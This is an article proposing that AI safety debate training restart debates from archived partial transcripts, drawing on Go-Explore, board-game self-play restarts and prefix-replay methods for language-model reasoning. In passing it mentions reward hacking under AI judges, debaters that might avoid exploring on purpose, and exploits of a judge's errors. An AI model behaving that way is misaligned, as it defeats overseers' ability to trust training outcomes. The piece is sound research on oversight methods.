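# Restarting AI debates from archived partial transcripts

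## Debate training, missed refutations and the Go-Explore method

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge alone. Two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict determines the training reward. Proponents hope that a debater who makes a false claim will lose because the opponent will show the judge the flaw. This requires the opponent to come across the flaw during training.

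Restarting debates from archived transcripts is a proposal for cases where the opponent misses a refutation. It borrows from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms used in video games and simulated robotics. These algorithms store the places an agent has reached and return the agent to them to explore further. In debate, each stored place would be an unfinished argument.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer; the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Each turn is called a ply. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

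Irving and colleagues use the running example of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further point that would change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn from one game of Go between two professionals which of them is probably better.

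All of this rests on what they call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical matter, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast checking procedure H. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she can say some x such that H favours her whatever reply y Bob makes. More turns add more alternating quantifiers. With polynomially many turns, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A false claim loses here because, somewhere among all the possible replies, there is one that H accepts as a refutation, and an optimal Bob finds it.

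In practice, debaters only approximate optimal play, which they learn through self-play, with one model playing both sides. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by self-play in Go, chess and Dota 2, but knew of no theory explaining why it should converge stably to optimal play. Their own experiment used tree search instead of trained debaters. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who saw nothing else, and the search chose each pixel after 10,000 rollouts, each a sampled continuation to the end of the game. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six pixels from a debate. So much search over so few moves made a missed reply unlikely, but a debater who writes sentences has far more possible replies and no comparable search to choose among them.

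Language models are now trained this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and in a longer version Alice answers the criticism. A weaker model, which is not updated during training, then judges the debate by voting eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, apart from penalties for format and length. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. But when Alice speaks twice, her solution and her rebuttal earn the same reward, even if one is good and the other is bad.

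### How a refutation goes missing

In reinforcement learning, a model usually samples several responses, and training raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. An argument that appears in no sample earns no reward, so training does not directly make it more likely. In effect, Alice's claim has to survive only the replies Bob happened to try, rather than any reply he could make. If her claim is false and the refutation is not among those replies, she wins and training makes the claim more likely. This is an inference from how the reward works; Irving and colleagues do not put the problem in these terms. Generalisation reduces the problem somewhat, since a debater who has learned to catch one kind of error may catch the same kind elsewhere.

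Refutations that take more than one ply are harder to learn. Suppose Bali really is the better holiday and Bob proposes it. Alice raises the passport problem, and Bob, who hasn't yet discovered the expedited passport service, replies with a weak argument about beaches. The judge picks Alaska. Because Bob lost the debate, the update lowers the probability of everything he said, including Bali, even though Bali was the right move and his mistake came a turn later. Bob is now a little less likely to open with Bali, so he less often reaches the position where the expedited service would matter and has fewer chances to discover it. After enough rounds he may just say Alaska too. Both debaters then agree, so the reward stops changing and training looks finished.

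Scoring each statement separately would be an obvious fix, but mistakes can be hard for a judge to identify. Irving and colleagues considered a variant of this kind and noted that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but can hardly tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the finished game. They also described how debaters can lose refutations they once had. Both agents become honest and fall out of practice at pointing out lies, then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents this cycle, but is not guaranteed to.

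The same gap appears in work on what a developer would have to prove. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, needed training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, a point where neither debater could gain much from any other policy. What a developer can observe is weaker: further training brings less and less improvement. Training might have stopped at a local optimum instead, and Buhl and colleagues write that they have no good evidence against this. (They worry more about debaters that avoid exploring on purpose.)

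*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests what a missing refutation looks like in debates about code. Useful objections built a real counterexample or traced the program against its specification. In most of the failures, the critic or the judge accepted the other side's way of dividing up the problem, or treated claims and supplied examples as verification. This is equally consistent with a critic whose training never rewarded the counterexample and a critic too weak to build one.

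More exploration can help only when the model is able to produce the refutation but habitually responds in other ways. Some flaws are computationally infeasible for either debater to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Returning to the same point in the debate would not change that.

### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) addressed a similar problem in two Atari games on which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of precise actions may separate one reward from the next. Pitfall adds small penalties along the way, and agents learned from these to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Bob's retreat from Bali follows the same pattern, in that the opening of a good plan is punished because the payoff lies beyond anything the agent has tried.

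The standard approach was to reward agents with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested two reasons why the bonus was often not enough.

Detachment means losing track of promising places. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, collecting bonuses, then wander into the east maze and explore all of it. By then it has used up the bonus along the path to the western frontier, and training on the east maze has overwritten what its network learned about getting there. The agent then has no incentive to return and explore the rest of the west maze.

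Derailment means failing to get back to a place worth revisiting. Training mixes random actions into the agent's play so that it tries new things, but those actions can also stop it from getting back. If a route takes 300 exact actions, and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random action that ends the attempt, the agent arrives about 5% of the time. With less randomness, it arrives more often but barely explores from there.

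Go-Explore deals with both by remembering states explicitly and by keeping the return separate from the exploring. In the version that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, describe, the archive starts with only the initial state and grows by repeating four steps:

1. Select a stored state at random, with a preference for the less visited. In most of the Atari runs the weight was W = 1/√(C + 1), where C counts the earlier bouts of exploration that passed through that kind of state.
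2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from it. In Atari this meant up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action so that the agent kept moving in one direction.
4. Update the archive. A new kind of state goes in, along with the route that led to it. If the state is of a known kind but the new route scores higher, or scores the same and is shorter, the new route replaces the old one.

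The method calls a "kind of state" a cell. Games have far too many states to store one by one, so the archive groups similar ones and treats each group as a single entry. The 2019 version did this crudely, by shrinking each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and putting frames that then looked identical in the same cell. The later version adjusted the shrinking during the run, favouring settings that spread recent frames evenly over roughly a target number of cells. The method fails if every frame gets its own cell, because the archive becomes unmanageable, or if all frames share one cell, because there is never anything new to find.

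The agent can return to a cell either by loading a saved simulator state or by following a policy trained to reach that cell. Loading a saved state returns the agent immediately, and in the 2019 experiments it cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten compared with replaying the actions. The trained policy follows the chain of cells that previously led to the target. This takes more steps because the agent has to make the journey each time, but it also works in environments that can't be restored to an earlier state. The policy helps with exploration too, and on both games it eventually discovered over four times as many new cells as random actions did.

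Exploration by reloading produces a list of actions that works only if the game runs exactly as before. A later phase, robustification, turns such lists into a policy that can handle randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues did this with the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a successful route and trains it there until it scores at least as well as the original. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the training, until the agent can play the whole route from the beginning. In 2019, learning from a single route worked in 40% of attempts, while all five attempts with ten routes each succeeded.

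On Montezuma's Revenge, the 2021 version of Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, against a previous best of 11,618. When the researchers defined cells by room, position, level and keys held instead of by shrunken images, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The choice of cells can therefore greatly affect the score.

In the 2019 experiments, 57 runs finished the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the player stay in a treasure room while gems kept appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues could recognise those routes and filter them out. A search through debates would presumably find the judge's errors in the same way, but they would be much harder to recognise.

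### Transcripts as stored states

The proposal treats partial transcripts as the stored states. A partial transcript, or prefix, is the visible text of a debate up to some ply. The training procedure would archive promising prefixes and group similar ones into cells. It would then pick a prefix, give its text to the debaters, and sample new continuations through to a verdict.

In the holiday debate, the archive might hold the exchange up to Alice's objection about the passport. Bob could then try many replies to it, even if he now rarely opens with Bali, and one of them might mention the expedited service. Training would reinforce the reply that won. Bob would then start to win debates that begin with Bali, so the opening would become worth playing again. The backward algorithm works in the same order, from the end of the route to the beginning.

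## Board games: starting self-play from archived positions

The closest tested analogue to a debate archive comes from board games. Programs learn Go, chess and Connect Four, all two-player zero-sum games, through self-play, and several researchers have started some of those games from stored positions.

Most of this work builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network gives a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result (the value). Before every move, a tree search uses both to look ahead, mostly exploring the moves that seem promising. The network then learns to predict how often the search explored each move and who won the game, which makes the next search stronger.

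### Search control and restart distributions

Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook uses "search control" to mean choosing the states and actions from which simulated experience begins. AlphaZero makes no such choice, since it starts every game from the initial position. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) argued in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that this slows learning. AlphaZero picks moves at random only during the first few turns, then plays the move its search favoured. Its games therefore vary much less later on than near the opening, and many finish before they reach deep positions. More randomness would cover more positions, but the network would then learn how positions turn out under weaker play. Each game also produces only one result, which all its positions share, much as Alice's solution and rebuttal share one reward.

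A restart distribution ρ gives each state s a probability of being the starting point. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, studied how this choice affects learning. As Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restate the idea, the learner minimises

L(w) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) (q(s, a) − q̂(s, a))².

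Here π is the policy, q(s, a) is the true expected reward for taking action a in state s and then following π, and q̂ is the learned estimate, with parameters w. Errors therefore count more in states where training often begins.

Uniform restart gives every stored state the same chance of being chosen, while prioritised restart favours states where the value estimate has been most wrong. Prioritising old experience for replay can bias learning, because the learner sees some recorded outcomes too often. Tavakoli and colleagues note that restarts avoid this bias, since everything after the starting state is new experience. The same would hold for debates, because the current debaters would write every continuation afresh even if the choice of prefixes were skewed.

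### Go-Exploit

Trudeau and Bowling's algorithm, Go-Exploit, starts each game either from an archived position, with some restart probability, or from the initial position. AlphaZero then plays as usual, except that its few random moves now come just after the chosen starting position.

In different versions, the archive held either positions from self-play games or positions that the search had considered while looking ahead, whether or not they were played. Errors in the estimates for these searched positions matter because the estimates influence the choice of move. An expanding archive kept every position, a circular archive kept a fixed number of the most recent ones, and a reservoir archive kept a fixed-size random sample of all positions so far. Starting positions were drawn uniformly from the archive's entries. Because the archive did not merge duplicates into cells, common positions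 came up more often, whereas Go-Explore favors rarely visited ones.

Go-Exploit also differs from Go-Explore in when it explores, as its name suggests. Go-Explore's "go" step is exploitative, returning the agent to a state on a high-scoring route. Go-Exploit explores during the "go" step, which can start the game almost anywhere in the tree, so the program can then play closer to its best. In Connect Four, three of the four Go-Exploit variants did best with less randomness than AlphaZero needed. The evidence from Go is less clear, because the three variants that used fewer random moves also had a search setting that gives more attention to neglected moves.

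This reversal would probably not suit debate. If Bob restarts after the passport objection and gives his usual best reply, he will talk about beaches again. AlphaZero examines alternatives before each move even when it plays to win, but a debater who samples a single reply does not. Debaters restarted from an archive would need to explore deliberately, as in Go-Explore.

Trudeau and Bowling tuned each algorithm separately and then ran it 30 times per game. The table gives Go-Exploit's win rates against AlphaZero at two points in training.

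| Archive | Connect Four, step 300 | Connect Four, step 600 | 9x9 Go, step 300 | 9x9 Go, step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited positions, expanding | 53.8% | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Visited positions, circular | 48.3% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Searched positions, reservoir | 51.3% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Searched positions, circular | 58.2% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

The type of archive mattered much less than having one. In Go, Go-Exploit's advantage was mainly that it learned faster, and by the end AlphaZero did about as well against a fixed reference opponent. In Connect Four, AlphaZero could also reach Go-Exploit's final level with different settings, but it took longer.

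Part of the explanation is that games from later positions are shorter. In 9x9 Go, AlphaZero completed about 75 games per learning step and every Go-Exploit variant completed more than 147, so the network trained on more independent results. Go-Exploit also visited more distinct positions deep in the game. Its value estimates were better even on complete games from the initial position, the only kind AlphaZero trains on. The average squared error on these games in Go was 0.214 to 0.241, against 0.293 for AlphaZero, so practising the later stages evidently didn't weaken its evaluation of the beginning.

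These results come from very frequent restarts. In Go, the best restart probability was 0.9 for all four variants, and in Connect Four it ranged from 0.9 to 1. Trudeau and Bowling did not test any probability below 0.75.

Board games and debate also differ in how a discovery about a late position improves opening play. Once AlphaZero values a late position correctly, its searches from earlier positions can use the new estimate. A debater that doesn't search has to play the opening again and win before it learns that the opening is better. Bob's discovery of the expedited passport service would improve his opening only if he sometimes proposed Bali, so a substantial share of training debates would still have to start from the beginning.

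### KataGo's varied starting positions

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program, varies its games without a large archive. Each game opens with a random number of moves drawn directly from the policy, about 14 on average on a full-sized board. In 5% of games, the program picks 3 to 10 random candidate moves at an early point, evaluates each once and plays the best. It then adjusts the second player's compensation points to make the game fair and plays to the end.

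The remaining method comes closest to searching for missing refutations. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, usually drawn from its policy and occasionally chosen at random, and runs a full search for the reply. This gives the network some training in refuting moves that a full search might never choose. KataGo doesn't play these branches to the end, so it uses the search's estimate in place of the game's result.

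Wu thought these settings probably had only a limited effect on strength. He included them mainly so that KataGo could analyse amateur games, which contain mistakes that strong programs don't make. When Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's openings and branches to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned slightly faster than without them but clearly more slowly than Go-Exploit. Adding the branches to Go-Exploit made little difference.

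### Regret-Guided Search Control

Uniform selection treats a position that the program mastered long ago the same as one it still gets wrong. Regret-Guided Search Control, which Tsai and colleagues published in February 2026, restarts mostly from positions where the program's judgement and the result were far apart. For a position sₜ in a finished game, the regret is

R(sₜ) = (1 / (T − t)) Σᵢ₌ₜᵀ (V(sᵢ) − z)²,

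where z is the result, T marks the end of the game, and V(sᵢ) is the search's value for the move it chose at sᵢ. (The sum has one term more than the divisor, so this is only roughly an average.) Suppose a player wins, so that z = 1, after the search had rated the last four positions at −0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for that player. The regret is 4.26/3 = 1.42 at the first of these positions and 0.26 at the third. A high value marks the start of a long misjudgement.

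However, high regret does not always mean that the evaluation was wrong. A program can correctly judge a position as winning and then blunder, so that the result contradicts a sound estimate. In one of Tsai and colleagues' examples, as the program learned a Go position that White should win, regret fell in the games White won and rose in the games Black won. Both kinds of error are worth practising in a board game, but in a debate the high regret could come from a wrong verdict instead.

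#### Ranking positions by regret

The formula needs a finished game, but many interesting positions appear only inside the search. A network could predict regret for any position, but Tsai and colleagues found this hard to train because nearly all positions have regret close to zero, and the regret of high-regret positions falls once the program starts practising them.

They therefore trained a network to rank positions instead. It gives each position s a score γₛ, and a softmax turns the scores for a set of candidates S into probabilities:

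ρ(s | S) = exp(γₛ) / Σₛ′ exp(γₛ′).

Training minimises

L = −log Σₛ ρ(s | S) exp(R(s)).

The loss is lowest when all the probability is on the position with the highest regret, so the network only has to rank the top positions correctly. A separate output still estimates the amount of regret, which the buffer needs for positions that no game has reached. In all three games that Tsai and colleagues tested, choosing positions by rank produced stronger play than choosing them by predicted regret.

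#### The buffer

After a game, the ranking network picks the highest-scoring position from the moves played and the search trees. This position goes into a buffer of fixed size, which held 100 positions in the main experiments. Once the buffer is full, a new position replaces the one with the lowest regret, but only if the new position's regret is higher.

When the program restarts, it chooses position sᵢ with probability

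P(sᵢ) = R(sᵢ)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ R(sⱼ)^(1/τ).

Tsai and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.1, which is a strong preference: a position with twice the regret of another comes up about a thousand times as often. After each restarted game, a moving average updates the stored value:

R_new = (1 − α) R_old + α R(sᵢ),

with α = 0.5. One lucky win therefore doesn't remove a position from practice, but repeated good results gradually make room for others.

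The restart probability was 0.5. At 0.9, play in Hex improved early and then became unstable, and play in Go was slightly less stable. Go-Exploit worked well at 0.9, but its archives typically held a million positions or more. A hundred positions may be too few to restart from that often.

#### Results

The first test was a toy problem in which an agent walks down a binary tree of five or six levels. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and only one leaf always gives 1. Tsai and colleagues compared always starting at the root, restarting from random visited nodes, and restarting from visited nodes with probability proportional to their regret. The regret method had the highest average reward over 25 seeds. But this test defined regret more simply than the board game experiments did, as the gap between the best value the agent had found below a node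 and its current estimate for an action there. The result therefore supports prioritising restart positions in general more than it supports the formula used for board games.

They then trained AlphaZero, Go-Exploit and the regret-guided method on 9x9 Go, 10x10 Othello and 11x11 Hex. On average, the regret-guided method finished 77 Elo rating points ahead of AlphaZero and 89 ahead of Go-Exploit. A 77-point lead corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker player. All three methods trained on the same number of positions, but their computing time differed. With the small network used in these runs, each iteration of the regret-guided method took about 1.25 times as long, so part of its lead came from extra computation. With a larger network, the extra time fell to about 3%.

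### Why Go-Exploit fell behind AlphaZero

The two averages imply that Go-Exploit ended about 12 Elo below plain AlphaZero, although Trudeau and Bowling had found it clearly stronger. The reversal looks less serious in the results for individual games. The first column below is derived from the Elo leads that Tsai and colleagues report, and the others give win rates against established programs outside the experiment.

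| Game | Go-Exploit's Elo relative to AlphaZero | AlphaZero against outside programs | Go-Exploit against outside programs | Regret-guided against outside programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 Go | −20 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10x10 Othello | +20 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11x11 Hex | −38 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero against the outside programs in all three games, although the difference in Othello is within the margin of error. In Hex, it had both its largest Elo deficit relative to AlphaZero and its largest advantage against the outside programs. The choice of opponent probably explains some of this discrepancy. The Elo ratings come from matches against an AlphaZero model saved halfway through training, and AlphaZero may be unusually good at beating an earlier version of itself. Each evaluation also had only 200 games, so the Elo difference between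 evenly matched players is uncertain by about 50 points either way. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment twice, which reduces the uncertainty, but a 12-point difference is still too small to be meaningful.

Training was also longer in the 2026 runs, which used 48 million positions, while Trudeau and Bowling's runs in Go used about 3.7 million (900 steps of 4,096). Go-Exploit led early in the longer runs as well, but then its advantage shrank. The advantage had already begun to shrink in the 2023 runs, where Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero in Go fell from almost 80% at step 300 to about 65% at step 900. The two papers may largely describe different parts of the same learning curve.

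Other differences make a direct comparison harder. The 2023 networks had ten blocks of layers and the 2026 networks had three, and the search in Go was twice as deep in 2023. Trudeau and Bowling tuned each algorithm separately, whereas Tsai and colleagues used shared settings across algorithms. Tsai and colleagues also list a restart probability for their own method but none for Go-Exploit. On this evidence, uniform restarts speed up early learning but may add little later. The 12 Elo gap is poor evidence that they do harm.

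Tsai and colleagues also tested the late stage of training directly. They took a strong 9x9 Go model that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo model with the same number of blocks, and trained it for another 40 iterations with each method. The regret-guided method raised its win rate to 78.2%. The win rate was 70.2% with AlphaZero and 69.2% with Go-Exploit, neither a meaningful change. Debaters built from a capable language model might resemble this case more than a program that starts from random play. If so, picking prefixes uniformly from the archive could mean that most restarts go to arguments the debaters already handle well.

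It is harder to tell how much the program corrected the specific errors it practised. The average regret of Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the buffer to 0.296 when they left. Some of that fall would happen without any learning, because positions enter after an unusually bad result and the next result is likely to be closer to average.

A more convincing case is a Go position where White could win only by forming a seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. From this position, the program's win rate against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47% to over 90% within a few iterations. The improvement carried over to a different position with the same structure, where the win rate rose from 47% to 85%. Tsai and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often such transfer happens. But it resembles the hoped-for result in debate, where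 practising one refutation would teach a debater to find others like it.

### Restarting on an untried move

Returning to a difficult position is of little use if the program then makes the same move as before. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), about half of the program's games start from an archived position, and each of these must take a branch that the original game did not. The archive marks that branch as used and removes the position once it has no suitable branches left.

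A position qualifies as a starting point if the original game had at least 15 plies left, neither side was clearly winning, and two or three moves accounted for 85% of the search. These rules select positions with a few serious options. The program draws 30% of its starting positions uniformly. For the rest, it weights each position by the square root of its value correction, which is half the absolute difference between the network's estimates before and after search. The square root keeps a few positions with very large corrections from dominating the draws.

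This priority can be computed as soon as the search finishes, whereas regret can't be computed until the game's result is known. It also depends on the search being more accurate than the network's initial estimate. A debate system would need a substitute for the search, such as a more careful second assessment of the same prefix.

Braun's program reached a strength of 3,251 on his benchmark scale after 2.5 days of training on eight graphics cards. The system completed 3.25 million games, which shows that archived restarts can run at scale. Braun did not measure how much the restarts contributed, so it is unclear whether they made the program stronger.

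### Weaknesses that self-play does not reach

An archive filled by self-play can hold only positions that the program played or considered. This seems to be a serious limit, judging by the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games by luring it into misjudging large circular groups of stones. KataGo was superhuman, but it had not learned through self-play to defend against this trick, even though amateurs can easily learn to.

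*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined the attempted repair. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, it beat the program in 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another version of the adversary won 56% of games against a KataGo model from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

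Restarts taught KataGo to answer the attack it had practised against, but it did not reliably learn to answer close variants. This is a reason to be more cautious about the encouraging seki example. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be part of the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore. Two copies of one debater have the same problem. An archive could help them return to a refutation they nearly found, but someone else would have to supply the starting transcript for a kind of argument that neither copy ever approaches.

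### What a board supplies that a debate lacks

All these systems rely on exact rules. A program can search because it can list the legal moves, simulate any of them and detect when the game is over. A debate has no such list of replies. "Try an untried branch" is a precise instruction in chess, but it is less precise in a debate, because two differently worded answers to the passport objection may be the same argument.

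The rules also determine the winner, so the scoring is correct even when the play is poor. Regret is meaningful because of this. An earlier version of Braun's system stopped long games at a fixed length and used a shallow search to estimate who would have won. At the worst point, about 30% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of new training positions carried one of these estimates. The errors made the program worse at finishing games, so even more games reached the limit. Braun replaced the estimate with a full search and restored endgame positions to the training data. A debate has no final position that determines the winner, so every result in the archive would depend on the judge.

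A program can save the complete state of a board game and later resume exactly the same game, because the rules specify everything that matters. In chess, the state includes the position of the pieces, castling rights, whether an en passant capture is available, the count towards a draw by the fifty-move rule, and how often each position has occurred. A debate transcript records what the debaters said, but how they continue may also depend on things the transcript leaves out.

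## Language-model reasoning: saving partial solutions and resuming them

Text is easier to resume than a video game. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) using probabilities that depend on the tokens before it. If a training program supplies the first half of a solution, the model continues with the same probabilities as if it had written that half itself. Go-Explore needed a saved simulator state or a trained policy to return to a cell, but a training program can resume a solution just by pasting in its text. Because the model samples its tokens, one prefix can lead to many endings.

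Several research groups have trained single models on mathematics and code by saving partial solutions and resuming them. These tasks have no opponent, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. But the models can lose good ideas much as Bob lost Bali.

### Retrospective Replay

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay*, trace the loss to the early stages of training. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is

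P = ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the problem plus the text so far and aᵢ is the next token. Long solutions therefore fail often, even when the model is usually right. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it completes only about 12% of its attempts. Early in training, a model may hit on the right approach to a hard problem and then make a slip, and the update makes both less likely. Training also makes the model's answers less varied. By the time the model is skilled enough to finish the solution, it rarely tries that approach.

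Retrospective Replay saves such approaches while the model still produces them. It builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which a separate value model estimates the expected reward from each point in the text. After each attempt at a problem, the program finds the prefix with the highest estimated value and adds it to a buffer. If the attempt failed, this prefix should end before the mistake, and the program also stores the highest-value prefix of a reference solution from the dataset.

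The buffer holds up to five prefixes per problem. The program counts how often the model has restarted from each one and favours those with low counts, much as Go-Explore favours rarely visited cells. When the buffer is full, a new prefix replaces the one with the highest count. A prefix is also removed as soon as the model completes it correctly. Value estimates are unreliable at first, so the program stores nothing until the value model's loss has stabilised.

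The restart probability starts near zero, when the model still explores well on its own, and then grows. In the published algorithm, it equals the completed fraction of the first pass through the data, and later passes use a fixed value. It would therefore rise to 1 during the first pass and then drop to the fixed value, which Dou and colleagues may not have intended. They tried values from 0 to 0.5, and 0.4 worked best. That is close to the 0.5 in regret-guided search and far below the 0.9 that suited Go-Exploit.

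On APPS+, a set of programming problems, a model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 35.2% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 31.7% under PPO. The gains in mathematics were smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 68.8% to 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 33.3% to 34.3% on the harder MATH dataset. Dou and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

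The comparison also somewhat favours Retrospective Replay because, unlike PPO, it can restart from parts of reference solutions. Dou and colleagues tested the two sources of prefixes separately on APPS+.

| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no restarts | 53.7% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| Prefixes from the model's own solutions | 56.9% | 22.3% | 5.7% | 34.2% |
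| Prefixes from reference solutions | 57.1% | 22.6% | 6.4% | 34.5% |
| Both | 57.3% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 35.2% |

The model's own prefixes are the better guide to debate, because debates usually have no reference transcript to borrow from. Used alone, they raised the overall score by 2.5 points, which was most of the gain from using both kinds of prefix. But they added only 0.7 points on competition problems. The competition scores are all consistent with a test set of about 140 problems, which would make 0.7 points a single problem. Lost ideas should matter most on hard problems, so this small gain is weak support for the diagnosis.

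Dou and colleagues think each source has a drawback. With reference solutions alone, training drifts towards imitation and the model explores less. The model's own prefixes can contain errors, even when the value model rates them highly, and continuing from an error may never lead to a correct solution. They suggest the model can still learn from these failures, but leave filtering out bad prefixes to future work.

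### First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore

The value model looks for promising prefixes. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, look for uncertain ones instead. The model first writes a solution to problem q. At each position k, the program then computes the entropy

Hₖ = −Σᵥ π(v | q, t₍<ₖ₎) log π(v | q, t₍<ₖ₎),

where t₍<ₖ₎ is the text so far and v ranges over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next one. The program cuts the solution at the positions with the highest entropy and samples several continuations from each cut. The share of correct continuations gives an estimated value V(Sⱼ) for the prefix Sⱼ.

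These estimates also adjust the strength of the update, through the factor

αⱼ = exp(V(Sⱼ₋₁) − V(Sⱼ)).

Suppose 25% of continuations succeed from one cut and 75% from the next. The program multiplies updates from the second cut by 0.61 to keep the model from settling too early on a path that already works. If the success rate instead fell from 75% to 25%, the factor would be 1.65.

Zheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and compared the results with an enhanced version of GRPO, a common algorithm that doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each against the group's average, so it provides no training signal when all the answers succeed or all fail. Average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.3% to 57.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 62.5% to 65.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5%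 to 60.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Results varied more on AIME24, a set of competition problems, where the largest model improved from 34.1% to 40.2% and the mathematics model stayed at 39.1%. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so some of these differences may come from the amount of sampling.

All the branches start from solutions that the current model has just written, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe keeping any prefixes between training steps. The method is therefore closer to Go-Explore's exploration step than to its archive. It can find alternatives near the model's current solutions, but it can't bring back an approach that the model has stopped producing.

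Entropy could also be a poor guide to the places that matter in a debate. If Bob always answers the passport objection by talking about beaches, his next words may have low entropy just where he needs a different reply. Elsewhere, high entropy might only mean that he could phrase the same argument in several ways.

### Masking the prefix in the loss

A restarted solution has an old part and a new part, and most of these methods train only on the new part. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give a simplified form of the loss:

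L = −Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ≥c log π(aᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ).

Aᵢ measures how well continuation i did relative to the others in its group, and c is the position of the first new token. The inner sum skips everything before c, so the prefix affects what the model writes next but receives no credit or blame itself. Without this mask, the update would treat old text as if the current model had chosen it. The same prefix may also return many times, and Dou and colleagues mask it to avoid training on it too heavily. (If all the continuations share a prefix and have equal weight, their scores cancel out on the prefix anyway, but common adjustments for length upset that balance.)

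A drawback of masking in debate is that Bob's earlier decision to propose Bali gets no credit when he wins from a restart after the passport objection.

In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the model the beginning of a reference solution when all its attempts at a problem fail. If the model then finishes the solution correctly, they train it on the whole text, including the beginning they supplied. If no continuation succeeds, they train it on the reference solution itself.

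A longer prefix makes success more likely, but it also means more text that the model would not have written. To balance the two, they favour prefix lengths t with a high value of

dₜSₜ,

where dₜ is the probability that the model finishes correctly in a different way from the reference, and Sₜ is the negative log probability of the remaining reference text. The product is small if the prefix is too short to help or so long that little remains to write. On two Qwen3 models, this approach solved more problems within 12 attempts than the alternatives they tested, although its average accuracy was slightly below the best. It depends on having a reference solution known to be correct. Training debaters on archived prefixes in this way could teach them the errors in those prefixes.

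### Transfer to the full problem

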